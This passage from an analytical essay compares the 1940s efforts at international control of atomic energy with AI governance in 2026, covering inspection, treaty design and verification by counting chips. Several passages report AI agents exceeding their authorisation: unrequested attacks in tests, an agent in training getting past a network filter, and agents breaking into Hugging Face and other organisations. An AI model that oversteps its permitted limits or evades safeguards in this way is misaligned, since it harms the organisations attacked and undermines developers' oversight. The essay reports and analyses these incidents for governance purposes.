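The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could do some of this reviewing. They would see models during development, which matters because outsiders' findings now often reach the public late. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack six weeks after the attack. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, though OpenAI may have known the result earlier.

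Working inside a company does not make an evaluator independent. The physicists who checked Teller's worry were themselves working on the bomb project. Evaluators need the freedom to publish and to choose their own tests, including tests of things the company considers settled. A company that picks the tests can leave out a mistaken assumption, such as the Castle Bravo designers' belief that lithium-7 would add almost nothing to the bomb's yield. Someone other than the company should pay the evaluators, and at least some of them should have no prospect of a job there. It would also help if each company had two groups of evaluators who did not see each other's work until both had finished.

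### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in 2026 because of safety problems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also halted outside cyber evaluations, because its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations that were badly configured.

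A longer list of restrictions followed in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

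The companies gave something up by pausing, and OpenAI stopped work in response to warning signs, which Compton and Oppenheimer never had to do. But a pause only provides time for a check. In each case, the company decided when to stop, what to fix and what would count as fixed. Being "confident" is also a weaker standard than the one Buck attributed to Compton, who at least named a number beforehand.

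On the day a company pauses, it could publish its conditions for resuming, then let outside evaluators decide whether it has met them. This might lengthen the pause by a few weeks, but the seven-month American lead over China leaves room for that, especially if OpenAI and Anthropic both accept the same rule.

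## Plans for international control

A rule that OpenAI and Anthropic both accept does not bind a company in China. American officials had the same problem with the bomb in 1945, because no law that Congress passed could stop another country from building one. That November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The United States proposed to the commission that an international body own or supervise the dangerous materials and plants. The Soviet Union offered a rival plan, and neither took effect.

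### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the UN talks. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and three of the others were executives from a telephone company, a chemical firm and General Electric. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants write that they started with very different views and agreed on the essentials after a month of studying the facts. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and then drafted most of the report.

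In November 1945, Bush had already suggested that countries first share basic science and then open their plants to UN inspectors, with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses at the end. The consultants thought the inspectors' job would be too hard. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so if every country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to detect small amounts being diverted from legal production. If they could account for plutonium only to within 1%, a country producing 600 kg a year could divert 6 kg, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained, and nobody could prove that it was missing.

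The inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would take a job that was only policing. They concluded that a ban on the bomb backed by international inspection "holds no promise" of adequate security (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and own and run all the refineries, separation plants and reactors that could supply a bomb. It would also do its own research on explosives, so that its staff could recognise a secret weapons project. With a licence, countries could still do research, make medical isotopes and run some power stations.

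This would have made inspection much easier. An inspector who found a national separation plant would not have had to work out its purpose, because the plant itself would have been illegal. Baruch kept this idea when he revised the plan. In his speech to the UN commission, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he said that visible operation by anyone but the Authority would be "an unambiguous danger signal".

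The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. A government could still send soldiers to seize the plant on its own territory, but everyone would know at once. The warning is useful only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{bomb}}$$

where the three times are how long other countries take to notice a violation, how long they take to stop it, and how long the violator needs to make a bomb. Baruch put the last at 12 months after a seizure, or less if the country had prepared in secret. If other governments needed six months to agree and act, they would have to notice within six months. They would notice a seizure within a day, whereas thefts from a national plant might go on for years.

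Spreading the plants had a serious drawback, though. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, while a country that hosted one of the Authority's plants could do it in a year. The plan made cheating easier to detect but left less time to respond.

The consultants relied too heavily on "denaturing", which meant mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope so that it would not explode. They hoped countries could then safely run power stations on the fuel. Denaturing works only partly for uranium, since a country with a separation plant can reverse it, and it does not reliably work for plutonium. The New York Times described doubts about the method within a month of the report, and Baruch told the UN that the public had overestimated it.

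The transition to international control would have been gradual. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was set up, industrial know-how when it took over the plants, and the design of the bomb last. The committee also noted that the United States would not have to stop making bombs at the start, and left the date to be decided later. This plan, like Baruch's later one, allowed the United States to keep its bombs until the end, though people often blame Baruch for that.

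### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and demanded a say in policy. Truman soon regretted the appointment. Baruch announced his version of the plan on 14 June, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later.

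| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases them | The Authority supervises them; private firms can keep mining | Countries keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| Punishment | Left open | Swift, with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own law; the veto stays |
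| American bombs | The US gives them up at a stage to be settled | The US gives them up once control is working | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The veto caused the most argument. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions, so the Soviet Union could have blocked its own punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. Baruch wanted no veto for countries that broke it. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that he finished his speech to warm approval, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

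The clause would also have added little security. Henry Wallace, now Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by declaring war, whatever the Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, so he could not easily give it up in negotiations.

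The order of steps mattered more, because Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs and continued to make more. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in bargaining, American ignorance of its ore and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go on with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan with little loss to itself.

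Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. Instead of an Authority, the UN would have had only two committees under the Security Council to exchange information and check compliance. Historians think the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to agree and made the proposal mainly for propaganda.

A technical committee of the UN commission reported in the autumn of 1946 that it saw no scientific reason why control could not work. At the end of December the commission approved recommendations close to the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists what appear to be the main points, including a treaty under which a deliberate violator would have no veto and steps that the commission would supervise. But the recommendations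 went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes what happened next. The Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted that the talks had reached a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

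### Testing the explanations

Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer considered Baruch's version a negotiating position, not something both sides could accept. A less provocative envoy might have kept the talks going longer, but the hardest points for Stalin to accept were already in the original plan. It would have let the United States keep making bombs for an unspecified time and would have sent foreigners to run plants inside the Soviet Union.

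Stalin's own wishes are a stronger explanation. He ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Besides his habits as a dictator, he had a military reason to keep them out, since they would have found the plants that American bombers would need to hit. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* draws on Soviet documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

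Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. This is limited evidence because it doesn't show what Stalin would have done if he had believed that Truman might give up the American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

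Truman had good reasons to keep the bomb. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and the bomb seemed to make up for the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Truman also accepted Groves's forecast of a long monopoly. If he had believed Bush and Conant instead, he would have had less to lose by sharing control, but he might also have decided to build bombs faster.

Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear bomb, and a listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for the same thing in a speech. Better forecasts of the Soviet bomb could therefore have made war more likely instead of making agreement easier. An attack might well have failed, because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the Soviet plants were.

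Secrecy shielded Groves's forecast from its critics. It also made a fair deal harder to design, because the United States was hiding how few bombs it had and how hard it was trying to buy up the world's ore. The spy scandal of February 1946 then turned the public and Congress against sharing anything.

Many of the plan's supporters were not committed to it. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy, and Baruch preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. After that, both governments kept talking largely so that the other would be blamed for the failure. This explains why nobody tried harder, but the difficulty was that nobody had found a treaty that served both governments' interests, since even a cynical government will sign one that serves its own.

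Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in late 1945, equal military power on both sides, or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power. Their conclusion seems right for 1946 but is less certain for 1944, because nobody tried approaching Stalin before the bomb existed, as Bohr wanted.

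### How the plan got as far as it did

Zaidi and Dafoe are as interested in the plan's early success as in its failure. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially proposed to hand it over to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the bomb had frightened officials and the public, the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already creating new institutions such as the UN. Atomic scientists also campaigned hard, and about thirty of them went to Washington in the last three months of 1945.

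The Acheson–Lilienthal report gained support because it came from people with different followings. Acheson had the State Department behind him, Lilienthal had liberals, and Oppenheimer had the scientists. In late 1945, by contrast, Byrnes had taken his proposals to Moscow without consulting important members of Congress, who then undermined the proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson had wanted concessions from Stalin in return for atomic information, but just before he retired in September 1945 he urged the cabinet to approach the Soviet Union directly.

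The scientists had limited influence. In 1946 they spent more effort on keeping the army out of atomic energy at home than on examining the plan for international control, and they were unprepared for Baruch's appointment. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after meeting him and kept him away from policy. Public support for international control was also weak. In October 1945, 67% of Americans wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% wanted the Security Council to control them.

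### Partial measures after 1949

Governments later settled for much less and achieved some of what the consultants had wanted. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with nuclear power if they promised not to use it for weapons. His offer led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency's inspectors check countries' records of nuclear material, but the agency does not own the material. By then prospectors had found so much uranium that nobody could hope to control every mine.

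The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed to have no nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, so Summerscales is wrong that the treaty legitimised the Indian and Pakistani programmes. North Korea joined and then announced it was leaving.

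Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but so do American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA later obtained wider powers in many countries. None of these measures stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of weapons.

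### Checking compliance without exposing too much

Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but governments will not grant access that reveals enough to help an enemy. Political scientists who compared 24 kinds of weapons technology found that the difficulty of satisfying both requirements depends largely on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely a country uses the technology. If the technology is used everywhere, inspecting it can reveal much else about the country.

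| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the technology itself hardly gets in the way | Warships and aircraft: governments can limit them with little intrusion |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: inspectors need close access, and governments can tolerate it | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: governments have agreed on almost nothing |

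Nuclear inspection is possible because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or its car industry. But a satellite designed to clear debris looks much like one designed to destroy other satellites, and the technology inside it has many other military and commercial uses.

The comparison holds other things equal, so it cannot show whether two governments want an agreement. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union did not want one enough to reach it, even though nuclear technology was in a category fairly favourable to agreement.

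AI models seem to belong in the worst category for international control. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and companies run models for banks, hospitals and armies on the same machines. Most proposals for AI treaties therefore start with the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, few companies make the best chips, and inspectors can count chips without access to the models themselves.

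### Draft treaties for AI

MIRI, the research group that commissioned Grace's study of Szilárd, has written one of the most detailed proposals. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, while people go on using existing AI. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the ban would cover every new model on that scale.

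Members would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. This number makes sense if one works out what a smaller cluster could do. An H100 in ordinary use performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the limit after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

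which is about five years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could break the rule only very slowly, or by combining many clusters, which would be harder to hide. Like the separation plants of 1946, a large unregistered data centre would be evidence of a violation whatever its owner was doing with it.

Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. One method, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, is for chips to save occasional records of the model they are training. The developer declares how it trained the model, and inspectors repeat small parts of the training inside a secure facility to see whether the results match the records. They do not have to take the model away. If a fraction $f$ of the chips is doing something forbidden and inspectors check $n$ chips at random, they catch at least one with probability

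$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the chips were being used to break the rules, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But this applies only to chips the inspectors know about, and assumes nobody has tampered with the records.

Better algorithms are harder to control. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could, after two years, match one that had needed eight times as much computing. MIRI's proposal would therefore lower the limits over time and ban research that makes training more efficient. A few people can do such research on ordinary computers, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcing this ban is probably the weakest part of the proposal, because a cheating government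 could let its researchers keep working on paper and in small experiments, then train models quickly if the agreement collapsed.

The draft would also let members act against a dangerous project in a country that had not joined, using force as a last resort. This threat would mostly deter smaller countries, because a nuclear power is hard to punish. Baruch's call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" had the same difficulty. MIRI's team accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

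A less drastic agreement could allow training but require safety checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance that could back each other up. They include security features built into chips, monitoring devices that inspectors attach to chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Acheson's consultants took a similar risk when they based part of their plan on denaturing before anyone had shown that it worked.

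Governments have so far chosen weaker institutions. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI. The panel can inform governments about the risks but has no power to carry out inspections.

### The US–China dialogue and the White House accord

The dialogue the United States announced after the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026 is closer to what Bohr wanted than to what Baruch proposed. Axios reported that the Americans called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although China said it valued the United States' use of the other term. The different names may be only diplomatic wording, or the two sides may expect to talk about different things.

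The separate channel for AI incidents could be useful even if the dialogue produces nothing. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, investigators had to establish that no person had ordered the attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. A quick call to explain would help, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the explanation unless the two sides had already agreed on what evidence to share.

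The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September covers only American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking some control over what outside evaluators publish, so it is unclear how much the public will learn from the auditors.

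Neither agreement limits what anyone may train, but the accord could help prepare for one that does. If the United States later promised China to cap chips and training runs, a company whose auditor already kept reliable records of them would have much less to do to comply. The US government would first have to make the audits compulsory, because China has no reason to give anything up for a promise that an American company can drop.

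### Designing a plan that could work

Supporters of a treaty should do the technical work before a crisis, when there is time to find mistakes. The consultants of 1946 had seven weeks to design a new world institution, and they got denaturing wrong. The United States could now build monitoring equipment for chips, install it in a few American data centres and pay outside teams to defeat it. It could invite Chinese engineers to try too, since China would not trust equipment that only Americans had tested. Even if no treaty followed, the companies running the data centres would have better security.

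In the meantime, the United States and China can agree on smaller things. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could next tell each other about very large training runs or exchange the results of dangerous-capability tests. The IAEA's history is encouraging because the agency grew from a modest beginning into a serious inspectorate, but this took decades, during which the arms race continued. Each small agreement on AI should therefore include a date by which the two sides will decide on the next one.

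They should also settle who gives up what, and in which order, before they argue about punishment. Suppose each side has secrets and advantages worth 12 points. If one side hands over everything first, it risks losing all 12. If the sides take turns giving up one point at a time, neither is ever more than 1 point behind. In 1946 the United States could have matched each part of a Soviet ore survey with a disclosure of its own, or with a halt in making bombs. This would have been risky, because the Americans would have revealed how few bombs they had, and the Soviet Union could not have made the location of a mine secret again. Concessions that cannot be divided or reversed should come last on both sides.

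For AI, each government could begin by declaring the chips in one data centre and letting the other side count them. Later visits could cover sites the visitors choose at random, and neither side would limit its AI training until those visits had worked. The United States controls the sale of the best chips, which China wants, and could offer to sell it more of them for data centres that carry monitoring equipment, with matching equipment in American ones. China would get computing power it now lacks, and the United States would learn how China was using it.

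## How far one nuclear case can guide work on AI

Each tool that scientists and officials used against the bomb depended on some fact about the bomb or its makers. Denying materials to a rival made sense because the materials were scarce, and the Army could keep scientists quiet because they worked on a government project. A tool that worked on the bomb should work on AI only where a similar fact holds for AI. One case also can't show which of its lessons are general, so it helps to look at other technologies, including one whose scientists did agree to stop.

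### Six features compared

| Feature | The bomb, 1939–1949 | AI in 2026 | Effect on the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Uranium ore, heavy water, huge plants | Advanced chips | Helps denial before training, hardly at all after an open release |
| Builder | States | Private companies | Weakens state secrecy, strengthens ordinary law |
| Purpose | A weapon | A product with many uses | Weakens bans, strengthens limits on particular uses |
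| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Break-ins by AI agents | Weakens the case for a treaty, strengthens early warnings |
| Moment of success | The Trinity test | None | Weakens a single safety check, strengthens repeated ones |
| Spread of knowledge | Years from a design to a bomb | Months from one company to the next | Weakens secrecy and publication restraint |

Chips are comparable to uranium only until a model has been trained, because anyone who then obtains its weights can skip the training. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She reports that even researchers who favour controlling chips see two limits to the comparison: chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and nuclear history has no equivalent to the release of a trained model.

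Private ownership makes restraint harder to start. Roosevelt could have slowed the only American bomb project with one order, but an AI company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. But courts and regulators have powers over companies that they never had over the Manhattan Project. Some of the works in Hatz's review suggest copying the law on nuclear power stations, which makes the operator pay for an accident, caps how much it owes and requires it to carry insurance. An insurer would then have its own reasons to ask how an AI company tests its models.

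People would also lose more from a ban on AI than from a ban on the bomb, because they already use AI for programming, research and much else. Nuclear technology had peaceful uses too, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report dealt with this by separating dangerous activities from safe ones. OpenAI tried something similar when it released GPT-6 Astra but restricted advanced cyber work to selected testers. This separation is harder to maintain for AI, because the same weights do both kinds of work and only refusals and filters separate the two.

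Hiroshima made international control a serious proposal, but it also prompted Stalin to order a crash programme. People who expect an AI disaster to make governments more cautious should expect some to speed up instead. Smaller AI incidents have come before any such disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, in a passage reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that the accident risks of AI could seem "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic". These risks seem less so since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A government institute can also now show a minister what a model did in a test, whereas Szilárd could offer Roosevelt only a prediction.

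AI development has no single moment of success, and this affects safety checks most. A lump of uranium-235 below the critical mass does not explode, and physicists knew they had to rule out igniting the atmosphere before one particular test. A model's abilities, however, grow during training and can grow again when someone gives it new tools, so a developer has to keep repeating the check. Countries also have no obvious point at which they have enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. A government in that position can safely agree to a limit, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for AI.

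How fast knowledge spreads matters most for secrecy. AI companies catch up with each other within months, so holding back a result makes sense mainly when someone can use the delay, for example to fix software.

### A bomb does not act

Zaidi and Dafoe say that nuclear accidents are probably easier to manage than AI accidents because bombs and power plants "are not complex adaptive (intelligent) systems". Unlike a bomb, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and in 2026 some agents chose steps that their developers had tried to prevent, such as getting past a network filter.

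Almost all the tools used against the bomb worked on people. A patent binds a manufacturer and an inspector watches a government, but neither would stop an AI system that tried to escape. Researchers who want to make a model reliable, or contain one that isn't, will therefore find few methods from the 1940s to copy.

Despite the objection, warnings, laws and treaties remain useful because they can influence people's decisions about whether to train a model, whom to give it to and how much to spend on safety. The objection may even strengthen the case for international control, because an AI system that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it, while the bomb gave its owner power over others. The closest nuclear parallel is the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

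Hatz describes a related argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from limiting the spread of the bomb. A shared danger from AI could make a similar agreement possible if both governments believe in the danger. Neither has yet accepted a limit on training, so they probably don't believe in it enough.

### Critics and defenders of the comparison

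Many critics think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the nuclear case to guide AI policy. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that tens of firms and countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. It recommends working on norms of responsible behaviour and studying cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy based on the analogy "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology. It warns that the comparison raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models and distracts from AI's economic benefits.

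Another worry is that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security, objects for this reason to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. The history of the bomb gives this worry some support, since an exaggerated fear of Germany helped drive the Manhattan Project and an exaggerated fear of Soviet missiles drove the build-up of the late 1950s.

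Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, argues that AI is more like nuclear weapons than electricity or the Industrial Revolution. He sees in both AI and nuclear weapons risks to whole systems, a need for coordination, and early years marked by brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

Hatz gives the fullest defence of the comparison. She accepts most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI but finds that researchers use nuclear history for purposes that do not require a close match. They draw on it for concepts that help people describe a rivalry precisely, such as deterrence, and for lessons about approaches that failed. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because the United States once officially proposed handing the bomb to an international body.

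Hatz is right about the concepts and the bold proposals, since they can be useful without being evidence that anything will work. But a failure like the Baruch Plan's is a warning for AI only if its causes, such as Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, have a counterpart today. Hatz also counts the discovery that a nuclear policy would not suit AI as a useful lesson. However, if a nuclear-style inspectorate would fail because software is hard to inspect, researchers can learn that by studying software, without studying the 1940s.

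Most critics of the nuclear comparison object specifically to using it as a reason to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their objections have much less force against other lessons, such as that officials should not let one man hold a report, or that a second team should check a safety calculation. Those lessons concern how people behave in organisations under pressure, so they apply to AI companies too.

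### Why people remember Szilárd

Szilárd became an example because the chain reaction turned out to work. Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it would have been "completely reasonable" to dismiss his patent on it in 1934 or 1935.

Szilárd's success is very weak evidence of how often speculative warnings come true, so it cannot show that a speculative warning about AI deserves belief. Suppose that in the 1930s 200 people predicted a revolutionary weapon on evidence as thin as his, and one of them was right. An official who believed them all would have been wrong 199 times, but a historian who starts from Hiroshima and looks for people who saw it coming will find only the one who was right. These numbers are invented, and nobody has counted the forgotten predictions.

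Szilárd's case shows that thinking about an unlikely danger can become useful when new evidence arrives, as it did in 1939. An official could reasonably have rejected his patent in 1934 and still wanted someone to keep following the physics.

AI Impacts looked for other cases in which people acted early on a new and speculative risk. The page that lists them, last updated in October 2017, has four entries, all about nuclear weapons: Szilárd's patent, his later campaign for secrecy, the Einstein–Szilárd letter and H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*. The entries are not independent, because Wells's novel influenced Szilárd. Two of them fit the description only loosely, since the letter came just six years before the bomb and AI Impacts doubts that Wells was trying to reduce the risk.

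Four entries from one story can't show whether such efforts are rare or usually fail. Early efforts against a danger that never comes are also hard to find, because no famous disaster leads historians back to them. If the efforts prevented the disaster, the danger may look imaginary afterwards. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He may have been too pessimistic, or the alarm he shared may have helped keep the number lower.

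As of 2026, AI work no longer fits the sceptics' description very well either. Leading researchers and the heads of the main companies have said publicly that they are worried. Incidents and tests now give frequent feedback, and warnings often concern the next few years. Cases in which respected scientists faced a near-term danger therefore deserve more weight as precedents than Szilárd's lonely position in 1934.

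### Lessons that recur in other technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The first four columns of answers below are Vermeer's, and the last two apply his questions to AI.

| | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Training a frontier model | Running an open-weight model |
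|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually smaller |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less over time | No | No | Yes | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Few |

His "no" for military uses of genetic engineering is doubtful, since people worried about such uses at the time. The more useful result is that AI fits in two columns, because training a frontier model looks much like nuclear technology, while running an open-weight model looks much like encryption.

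Encryption is the less familiar and more discouraging case. In the 1970s academics in the United States invented a strong method of encryption that anyone could use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the government from funding such research, then warned that a scientific meeting on it would break the rules on arms exports. After a public row, the NSA consulted academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed to limited reviews of research. For the next two decades the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export.

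The agreement collapsed as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. In 1996 a National Academies study concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government dropped most of the controls. Determined users abroad had got strong encryption anyway. The restrictions also left behind deliberately weak "export-grade" versions, and Vermeer connects this practice to flaws revealed in 2023 in a radio system used by emergency services.

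Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of relying on control over the distribution of software or model weights. This seems right for weights already released. The argument is weaker against guarding unreleased weights, because the encryption rules tried to stop the spread of methods that academics had published and companies wanted to sell. A company that keeps its weights secret only has to control its own computers.

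In more than one of these histories, governments controlled objects better than information, and rules lasted longer when the people who had to follow them agreed with their purpose. Ore purchases caused the Soviet Union real trouble for a time, but secrets about the bomb leaked and encryption spread despite export rules. The NSA won such agreement in 1979 but then lost it.

The third lesson is about timing. The internet's designers could have built it differently at little cost in the 1970s, but they did not foresee most of its dangers. By the time the dangers were clear, changing the design was expensive. Vermeer calls this the Collingridge dilemma, and Szilárd's proposals for secrecy ran into it too.

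Four technologies are still a small sample, and Vermeer chose them mainly because people were already proposing them as models for AI. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a random sample, though it is better evidence than the nuclear case alone.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The best comparison for the failed pact of 1939 is biologists' decision to pause some work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts how the pause came about. In 1972, Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the result into living *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment on hold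 after talking to colleagues.

The following summer, scientists at a conference heard about a method that made such combinations much easier. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made their letter public. Baltimore (2022), a biologist, recalled that the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg phoned a few people and formed a committee himself. The Academy later made it official.

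The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In July it published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg stresses in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that the letter did not ask for a general halt.

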